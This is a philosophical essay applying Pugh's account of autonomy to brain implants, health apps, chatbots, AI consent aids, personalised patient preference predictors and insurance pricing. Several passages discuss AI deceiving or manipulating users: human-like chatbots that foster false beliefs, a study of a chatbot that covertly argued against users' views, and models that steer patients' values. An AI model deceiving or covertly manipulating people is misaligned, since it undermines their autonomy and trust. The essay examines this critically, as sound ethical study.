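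Pugh applies the same test to ignorance. A true belief is decisionally necessary if you could not reach your goal in any nearby world without it. Suppose a patient accepts a treatment believing that she will avoid a side effect that occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. If she does get the side effect, she has still consented autonomously, because in many nearby worlds she has the same belief and the treatment goes well.

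The difficulty is deciding which facts to hold fixed. Pugh says that Sheila, who drinks contaminated water from her kitchen tap, fails the test because there is no nearby world in which she acts on the same belief and quenches her thirst. He says that a patient whose rare, undetected abnormality makes a side effect certain passes, because there are nearby worlds in which she doesn't have the abnormality. But there are surely nearby worlds in which Sheila's water is clean. Pugh doesn't explain why the contamination should be held fixed while the abnormality is allowed to vary.

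### Taking control of a brain implant

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest, which doctors and patients can adjust wirelessly. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, considered what would follow if somebody else took control of the generator. They knew of no such attack, but attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers had been documented.

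In the simplest case, a hacker switches off the implant that relieves Alex's Parkinson's symptoms. Alex can still decide what to do but may be physically unable to do it, so he loses practical autonomy. Switching an implant on can also take away practical autonomy. If a patient has validly refused stimulation, starting it frustrates her choice, even though it lets her move more easily.

Betty's case is less clear. She has severe anorexia, and stimulation has helped her to eat, but she wants to stop it because she sees anorexia as part of who she is. Her parents wonder about taking control of the device. If they did, and Betty then approved, on reflection, of her desire to eat, some theories would count the desire as her own. A historical theory might not, because she could object to the way she acquired it. Pugh and colleagues do not choose between these theories. Pugh's position in his book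 suggests that Betty could come to own the desire, but that would not give her parents permission to override her refusal.

The third patient, Carl, finds that stimulation relieves his tremor but also makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while Carl is in town, and Carl sexually harasses somebody. Afterwards he wonders whether he can ever be responsible for what he does. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of an attack might count as domination, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In his book, Pugh counts only actual interference as domination. On that view, nobody dominates Carl between attacks, although his constant doubt could still make it harder for him to take charge of his life.

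Some implants use an algorithm to decide when to stimulate the brain. A patient who consents to one no longer makes each of these decisions. The authors ask whether this always respects autonomy more than a well-meaning hacker would, but leave the question open. Consent surely makes a large difference, but only if patients understand the control they are giving up.

### A reminder to go for a walk

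Pugh applied his framework to AI in the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Seminar Does AI threaten Human Autonomy* (2020). He answered that it depends, because the same system can increase one element of autonomy and reduce another. He discussed mobile health tools such as the Fitbit, an exercise-tracking bracelet that had about 28 million active users, and mySugr, an app for people with diabetes. Developers were beginning to use AI to personalise the recommendations of such tools.

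Pugh argued that such tools could increase autonomy by giving people useful information about their health, though he warned that consumer devices were not always accurate. They could also help people keep to their plans. Fitbit, for example, awards badges for reaching milestones, and mySugr presents diabetes as a monster for the user to tame. Pugh granted that these techniques might be manipulative locally, if they lead people to do things they would not endorse on reflection, but he suggested that a gain in global autonomy could outweigh the loss of local autonomy. He also thought that giving patients more responsibility might foster their autonomy, although some patients don't want that responsibility.

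The chair, Peter Millican, asked whether more accurate information would nearly always enhance autonomy. Pugh said it would not. These systems can produce far more data than anybody can absorb, so somebody has to filter it, which involves value judgements. The way an app presents information also affects how much weight people give it. When Millican asked whether AI raises fundamentally new questions about manipulation, Pugh replied that in some ways it does not.

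Suppose Tom wants to lower his blood pressure and his phone reminds him to go for a walk. Pugh's theory would classify the reminder by how it influences him, even if he takes the same walk each time. A reminder that he has walked less than he planned, and that walking would help, is rational persuasion. Telling him that all his friends have already been out manipulates him psychologically, because it appeals to his wish to fit in. A reminder that a missed walk "doubles" some tiny risk, without the actual figures, would be informational manipulation if it led him to exaggerate the danger. If the phone wrongly reports that his pulse is dangerous, it deceives him in Pugh's sense, even if the cause is a faulty sensor.

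Pugh's point about global autonomy is strongest if Tom chose the goal and knew what kinds of reminders he would get, and much weaker if the company's real aim is to keep him using the app.

The philosopher Carina Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. In *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (2024), she notes that systematic assessments of AI's effects on autonomy are still rare, and offers a framework connecting problems that otherwise look unrelated. At the University of Oxford seminar, she distinguished similarly between making decisions that are our own and being able to carry them out. To illustrate the second, she recalled a hugging robot that kept hold of an engineer who wanted to leave the room.

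This is close to Pugh's division between deciding and acting, but it is less clear where deception belongs. When the app gives Tom a false pulse reading, he acts on his own values and nothing stops him. Prunkl discussed deception alongside manipulation, as a threat to making our own decisions. Pugh's separate condition on belief identifies the problem more precisely. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to correct the reading rather than have Tom reconsider his values.

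Prunkl also contrasted Cambridge Analytica's deliberate attempt to manipulate voters with biased search rankings that nobody intended, and said the two call for different responses from governments. Pugh's theory can explain why. Both might damage people's decisions, but only the deliberate attempt could also dominate them. A company that trains a system to hold people's attention falls in between, because it wants them to stay but may not know how the system does this. Pugh does not say how much of the process the company would have to intend.

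### Chatbots that change people's minds

In 2025 Beatrice Marchegiani argued that human-like chatbots undermine their users' autonomy by giving them false beliefs. Pugh's theory supports this for some decisions, whether or not the developers meant to deceive anybody. Suppose a user spends every evening with a chatbot because he wants its affection, but the chatbot has no feelings. His false belief that it does keeps him from getting what he wants. The same belief would probably make no difference when he asks for help with a tax form, and a user who knowingly enjoys the pretence doesn't hold that belief.

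Thomas Douglas has also examined when rational persuasion online is wrongful. Pugh can accept that it sometimes is, because he is discussing only how influence affects a person's autonomy, and persuasion might be wrong for other reasons. But persuasion with true statements can also be a problem for autonomy. A chatbot might offer a user dozens of sound arguments for one side and none for the other. Each argument would count as persuasion, but if the whole conversation left out a fact the user needed, Pugh's account would imply that the conversation was deceptive.

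This makes experiments on persuasion difficult to interpret. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied covert influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

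These results show how much people changed their minds, but Pugh's conditions concern how the change came about. The open conversation may have increased people's autonomy if it persuaded them with good reasons, and probably reduced it if it persuaded them with false claims. The covert chatbot had a much smaller effect, but hiding its purpose may still have wronged the people it failed to influence. To find out whether anybody lost autonomy, researchers would have to check what the chatbots told people and what they left out. They could also ask participants why they had changed their minds, and whether they still held the new opinion after learning how the chatbot worked. The answers would still be imperfect evidence, since people can repeat a chatbot's reasons without having thought about them.

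## What does the theory imply for AI that informs people or predicts their choices?

Anyone who advises a patient has to leave out some facts about a treatment, because nobody can use them all. Pugh proposes a way for doctors to tell which omissions matter. He does not apply it to AI, but it transfers fairly easily.

### Which facts does a patient need?

English law sets two standards for what patients should know. Consent is valid, and protects a doctor from a claim of battery, if the patient understands "in broad terms" what the procedure is. But the doctor may still be negligent if she doesn't disclose a material risk or a reasonable alternative. Pugh thinks autonomy supports this division, because only some true beliefs are necessary for an autonomous decision. Knowing more, such as exactly how risky an operation is, would still increase a patient's autonomy, and he thinks doctors also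 have a duty to help increase it.

To say how much doctors should disclose, he proposes a test called rational materiality. Information is material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that:

1. the patient needs it to appreciate facts that are likely to give them considerable reasons to choose or reject a treatment, and
2. average people are able to understand it and use it in their reasoning.

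The strength of a reason depends on how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and what the patient stands to gain. A 2% chance of dying is a weak reason to refuse a life-saving operation but a strong reason to refuse cosmetic surgery.

The *Montgomery* test depends partly on what the particular patient would find significant, and Pugh thinks patients can give a fact too little or too much significance. Jerry keeps taking antibiotics for a viral infection and wrongly thinks it doesn't matter that the infection is viral. Another patient is terrified of a heart attack and will do anything to avoid one. His doctor recommends exercise, which would greatly reduce his risk over the years, although vigorous exercise slightly raises the risk while it lasts. One study of healthy adults recorded one cardiac event in about 2.9 million hours of activity. Under *Montgomery*, the doctor should probably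 mention the short-term risk, since she knows he would care about it. Pugh thinks she may leave it out, because fear might lead the patient to give up exercise, which would make a heart attack more likely.

This is uncomfortable, because the man has told his doctor that he cares about this danger, and she may be wrong about how he would react. Pugh answers that doctors and patients should first discuss the patient's values and agree how strong a reason has to be before the doctor discloses it in detail. A patient could then ask to hear about tiny risks. Pugh admits that health services may not have time for such conversations, and he would not punish doctors who fall short.

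Suppose a hospital's AI system advises Marion, who is 84, to have heart surgery rather than drugs. If the system's predictions are much less accurate for people over 80, she needs to know, because otherwise she can't tell how strong a reason the predicted benefit gives her. She also needs to know if the system ranks treatments by survival when she cares more about living at home, or if its developer earns more when patients choose surgery. She wouldn't normally need to know how many parameters the model has. Pugh similarly says that patients rarely need to know how antibiotics kill bacteria, but they do need to know one consequence, that the drugs won't cure a virus.

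It is less clear whether Marion must know that the advice came from an AI system. If the advice is as reliable as a doctor's, its origin may give her little reason to accept or refuse surgery. But Pugh allows for personal reasons, so a patient who values advice from someone who knows what illness is like may have good reason to want a second opinion. Hospitals might also owe all patients this information as a matter of honesty, whether or not it affects their autonomy over the decision.

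Pugh's second condition refers to average people rather than the particular patient to avoid a circular definition. Decision-making capacity includes the ability to use material information, so he can't define material information by what each patient has the capacity to use. Under this condition, better explanations could expand what doctors have to disclose. If an AI system could help most people weigh small risks sensibly, perhaps by comparing them with everyday risks, more information would meet the condition. A system that just listed every reported side effect would make patients' decisions worse.

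### Help from a language model

In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose that language models should help patients through the consent process. People buying a house consult relatives, websites and lawyers, but patients often consent to treatment after a single conversation with a doctor. The proposal relies on a "scaffolded" view of autonomy that Wilkinson and Levy developed earlier. On this view, outside help is part of what makes a decision autonomous, not just an aid to a decision that people could in principle make alone.

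The process would have four phases. The patient first discusses her goals and values with a doctor. She then talks to a clinically validated system at home for as long as she likes, and can ask it questions she thinks are too trivial for a busy doctor. The system writes a report of her questions and concerns, including anything she seems not to have understood. Finally, the doctor goes over those points with her and confirms her consent.

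Pugh would probably welcome much of this. He wants a patient's consent to rest on her values, so he thinks doctors should draw those values out and that decision aids can be valuable in doing so. But his conditions apply to the patient's own beliefs and preferences. Suppose she can explain her choice only by reading out the chatbot's summary. On the scaffolded view, she might still count as understanding it, while Pugh would want to know whether she could connect the summary with her own life. Allen and colleagues say the practical benefits don't depend on accepting their view of autonomy.

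Allen and colleagues also worry that a model could steer patients while helping them clarify their values. Many people have no settled view of how much comfort they would give up for a longer life, and they form one only by making the choice. Asking them how many months they would trade for a better quality of life already suggests that they should think of it as a trade. Allen and colleagues would have the model offer several ways of weighing values and leave patients room to make up their minds. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to give computer recommendations too much weight. The doctor's final check is only a partial safeguard, since doctors can also trust the system's report too much, and the report will omit any misunderstanding that the system missed.

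Such steering would be hard to detect. A difference between the choices of patients who used the system and those who didn't wouldn't prove it, because effective help should also change choices. Allen and colleagues would instead check whether choices match the values patients had expressed beforehand, whether patients stand by them later, and whether they remember the key facts and can explain their decision. On Pugh's theory, one would look for roughly these signs of true belief and coherence. A skilful enough manipulator could produce all of them, so hospitals would also have to inspect the system's questions and wording, as Allen and colleagues recommend. They argue that this is easier with a language model than with doctors, who may not notice how they are presenting survival figures.

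### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

When an unconscious patient has left no advance directive, a relative may have to make a "substituted judgement", which means choosing what she would have chosen. Because relatives often get this wrong, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from population data. As *The enduring promise of personalising patient preference* (2026) recounts, some critics objected that such data would not reflect the patient's own reasons. Brian Earp, Rid, Wendler and others responded by proposing the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model adapted to the patient's own writings and other data about her. It would infer what she valued and predict what she would have chosen.

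The P4 began as a hypothetical program, but a team in Singapore is now developing a version of it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that shows people scenarios and learns how they weigh things like longevity, comfort and independence. People could therefore use it while they can still decide for themselves.

Pugh appears to have published nothing on personalised language models, so we can only infer what his theory implies about them. The closest passage in his book responds to Jürgen Habermas, who argued that parents may presume a future child's consent to genetic therapy for a terrible disease because everybody would want to avoid it. Pugh replies that if the child's autonomy is what matters, parents should ask what this child would accept rather than what everybody would. They can't answer that for an embryo, because the child's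 values may depend on whether they go ahead with the therapy. He thinks presumed consent becomes a useful guide only when a child has settled dispositions. By the same reasoning, he should prefer a personalised predictor of a patient's choices to one that uses population data, and trust it most when the patient's values have been stable for years.

Starke and Jox (2024) object in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that digital twins of patients do not respect their autonomy. A parrot can repeat its owner's words without having the owner's reasons, and reasons are central to Pugh's theory. Suppose that Isobel, the widow with pneumonia, loses consciousness before anybody can ask her about antibiotics, and a P4 predicts that she would refuse them. The prediction might be correct whether she would have refused because she felt her life was complete, was a fatalist, or dreaded swallowing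 pills. Pugh would give authority only to the first refusal. If she dreaded pills, her doctors could use a drip. So a P4 could always be right about what patients would say and still lead doctors to honour refusals that would have had no authority even if the patients had been awake to make them.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, say that the P4 is meant to infer deeper values and not just surface choices. Pugh's theory implies that this is the right aim. However, while developers can check the model's predicted choices against what conscious volunteers say they would choose, it is much harder to establish why the volunteers would make those choices, or whether their reasons would survive reflection.

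Even a correct prediction of a well-reasoned choice is not itself a choice. For Pugh, consenting to an injection means waiving your right not to have somebody put a needle in your arm, and the waiver has authority only if you make it autonomously. A prediction does not waive that right. Pugh also thinks there is no meaningful requirement to get consent from a patient in a coma, and that doctors should turn to advance directives, proxies and the patient's best interests. A proxy could consider a P4's output as evidence. Sometimes there may be no correct answer to predict. If a patient had sufficient reason to choose either of two treatments, a prediction of 55% for one of them might just mean that she had not yet made up her mind.

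The bioethicist Marco Annoni thinks substituted judgement is worthwhile but does not rest on respect for autonomy. As Earp and colleagues reconstruct his argument, respecting autonomy requires "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent". If doctors could respect a patient's autonomy just by acting on her presumed values, they could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever they reasonably thought she would prefer it, which would plainly be wrong. Annoni believes a P4 could instead help relatives honour the patient's unique identity.

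Earp and colleagues agree that identity matters, but they think Annoni's view of autonomy is too narrow. In their view, the secret placebo is wrong because a competent patient can decide for herself, and her actual choice comes first. When she can no longer choose, doctors can still respect her former autonomy by following the values she held when she could. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that following those values respects it more than relying only on other people's views of her best interests. They add that Annoni's standard would rule out advance directives, broad consent to research and emergency treatment of unconscious patients, which bioethicists generally consider compatible with autonomy.

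Their reply to the placebo case is convincing, but their other examples are weaker. People who write an advance directive or give broad consent have decided something, even if they didn't foresee every detail. A patient whose P4 predicts a refusal may never have considered the matter. Emergency treatment happens without any decision by the patient, but her interests alone easily justify it.

Pugh's distinction between local and global autonomy could settle part of this dispute. The unconscious patient makes no decision about her treatment, so Annoni is right that there is no local autonomy to respect. But treatment can still fit or conflict with the long-term plans on which her global autonomy depended. Earp and colleagues can argue that an accurate P4 helps doctors follow those plans.

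Marchegiani (2026), in *Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences*, argues that a P4 would be either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's digital footprint contains good evidence of what she wanted, people can read it themselves, with more of its context. If it doesn't, the model presumably has to guess. This objection is strong when the evidence is one clear email about life support, but weaker when it is spread over 20 years of messages that no relative could read in time. Even then, a model that found the relevant messages and showed them to the family might be better than one that generated answers as if it were the patient, since the family could see her reasons. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, also question the term "digital twin". It comes from engineering, where it refers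 to a model that precisely mirrors a physical system, and it makes claims about copying a person sound more scientific than they are.

### What if somebody else would choose better?

A person who can still choose might lose a great deal when a predictor is used to guide her care, unlike a patient in a coma, who loses nothing. Pugh asks whether your life would go better if a wise and benevolent friend ran it for you. The philosopher James Griffin wrote that even if such a "personal despot" could make him happier than he could make himself, he would want to remain his own master. Pugh calls this the personal despot argument and concludes that autonomy is valuable for its own sake, not just as a means to happiness. The despot's subject would still have pleasures that were good for him, but his life would not be his own. Pugh also thinks that other good things, such as achievements, contribute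 more to a life when the person has pursued them autonomously.

Mikhail Valdman objects that what we really care about is whether our decisions reflect our deepest values, which they can do even if someone else makes them. He imagines a committee of experts who know your goals and are better than you at working out how to reach them. Unlike the despot, they never change your goals. Valdman thinks you should let the committee decide, as people already let advisers manage their money. An accurate personalised model with the power to act would be much like this committee.

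Pugh gives two replies. The first is that some goals are what he calls process goods, which have value only if you achieve them yourself. A pianist who wants to play Rachmaninov's second concerto with her own interpretation can't leave the interpretation to experts. Other goals, such as financial security, are outcome goods, which keep their value even if somebody else achieves them for you. His second reply is that the committee takes away only local autonomy, to protect global autonomy. If we prefer the committee, it may be because we value global autonomy more.

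This concedes a lot to Valdman. Pugh seems to have little objection to a better chooser deciding for you if you have asked it to and only the outcome matters. He says that a patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best is expressing her autonomy, not giving it up, because recovery is usually an outcome good. Presumably she could say the same to an AI system. It would be different if she let the system decide what to say to her estranged son, since she probably wants the reconciliation to be her own doing. Leaving too many small decisions to a model is also risky, because people often discover what they value by choosing badly and regretting it. A model that always acted on the values they held last year would give them fewer chances to change their minds.

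It is harder to say whether anyone may use such a model on people who haven't asked for it. Pugh accepts a limited form of paternalism. Fred autonomously wants to lose weight, but buys useless products and keeps eating badly. Pugh thinks others might be justified in making unhealthy food harder for him to get, if his goal is an outcome good and they don't infringe a right that he hasn't waived. They must also know what his goals are, and since people seldom know this about others, Pugh expects such interference to be justified very rarely. A personalised model could seem to provide this knowledge, and a company might then claim to serve Fred's global autonomy while overruling his everyday choices. Pugh has warned that people can present their own view of what is good for somebody as concern for that person's autonomy. This would be harder to notice if the view came with a model's confident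 predictions. Pugh's condition about rights would still forbid treating a competent patient against her will, but it offers less protection against an app that hides takeaway menus without telling the user.

### Insurance

Insurers use predictions of people's risks to set prices. Pugh wrote about this in *Genetic information, insurance and a pluralistic approach to justice* (2021) and in a chapter on AI and insurance in the collection *AI Morality* (2024). He now leads a three-year project that began in September 2025. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Predictive Technologies, Ethics, and the Future of Insurance* describes the project's subject as the more personalised prices that AI, digital health tools and genetic tests make possible in life, critical illness and income protection insurance. One strand covers privacy, consent and data, and the other covers fairness, discrimination and solidarity.

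Autonomy matters most in the first strand. A customer who shares data from her fitness tracker should understand what the insurer might infer from it. On Pugh's test, such an inference would be material if it could substantially raise her premium. She also needs to be free to refuse. At first the insurer might offer a discount for sharing data and charge everybody else the old price. But once most healthy customers have accepted, it may assume that those who refuse are unhealthy and charge them more. In his book, Pugh follows Gerald Dworkin in pointing out that a new option can take away the one a person preferred, because declining the new option starts to count against them. Here, the customer who wanted to keep her data private and pay the old price can no longer do so.

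Consent does not settle how much each person should pay, however. If 100 people each insure against a loss of £100,000, and one of them can be expected to suffer it, each pays £1,000, ignoring costs and profit. Suppose a genetic test then shows that ten of them have a 5.5% risk and the other ninety have a 0.5% risk. If the insurer charges by risk, the ten pay £5,500 each and the ninety pay £500 each. Even if everybody fully understood the test and agreed to share the results, the ten would pay eleven times as much as the others because of genes they didn't choose.

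Whether that is acceptable depends on fairness and solidarity. The ninety may think it unfair to subsidise other people's risks, and the ten to pay for bad luck. Solidarity favours the old price, because everybody then shares the cost of misfortune. Pugh's theory of autonomy can't decide between these views, nor does he expect it to. He rejects what Onora O'Neill calls the "consumerist view", on which an action is justified if and only if it respects autonomy, and he argues that justice often has to come first when people compete for scarce medical resources. A government could therefore forbid insurers to use genetic results even if all 100 customers had freely agreed to share them, but it would have to defend the ban to the ninety, who would pay twice as much because of it.
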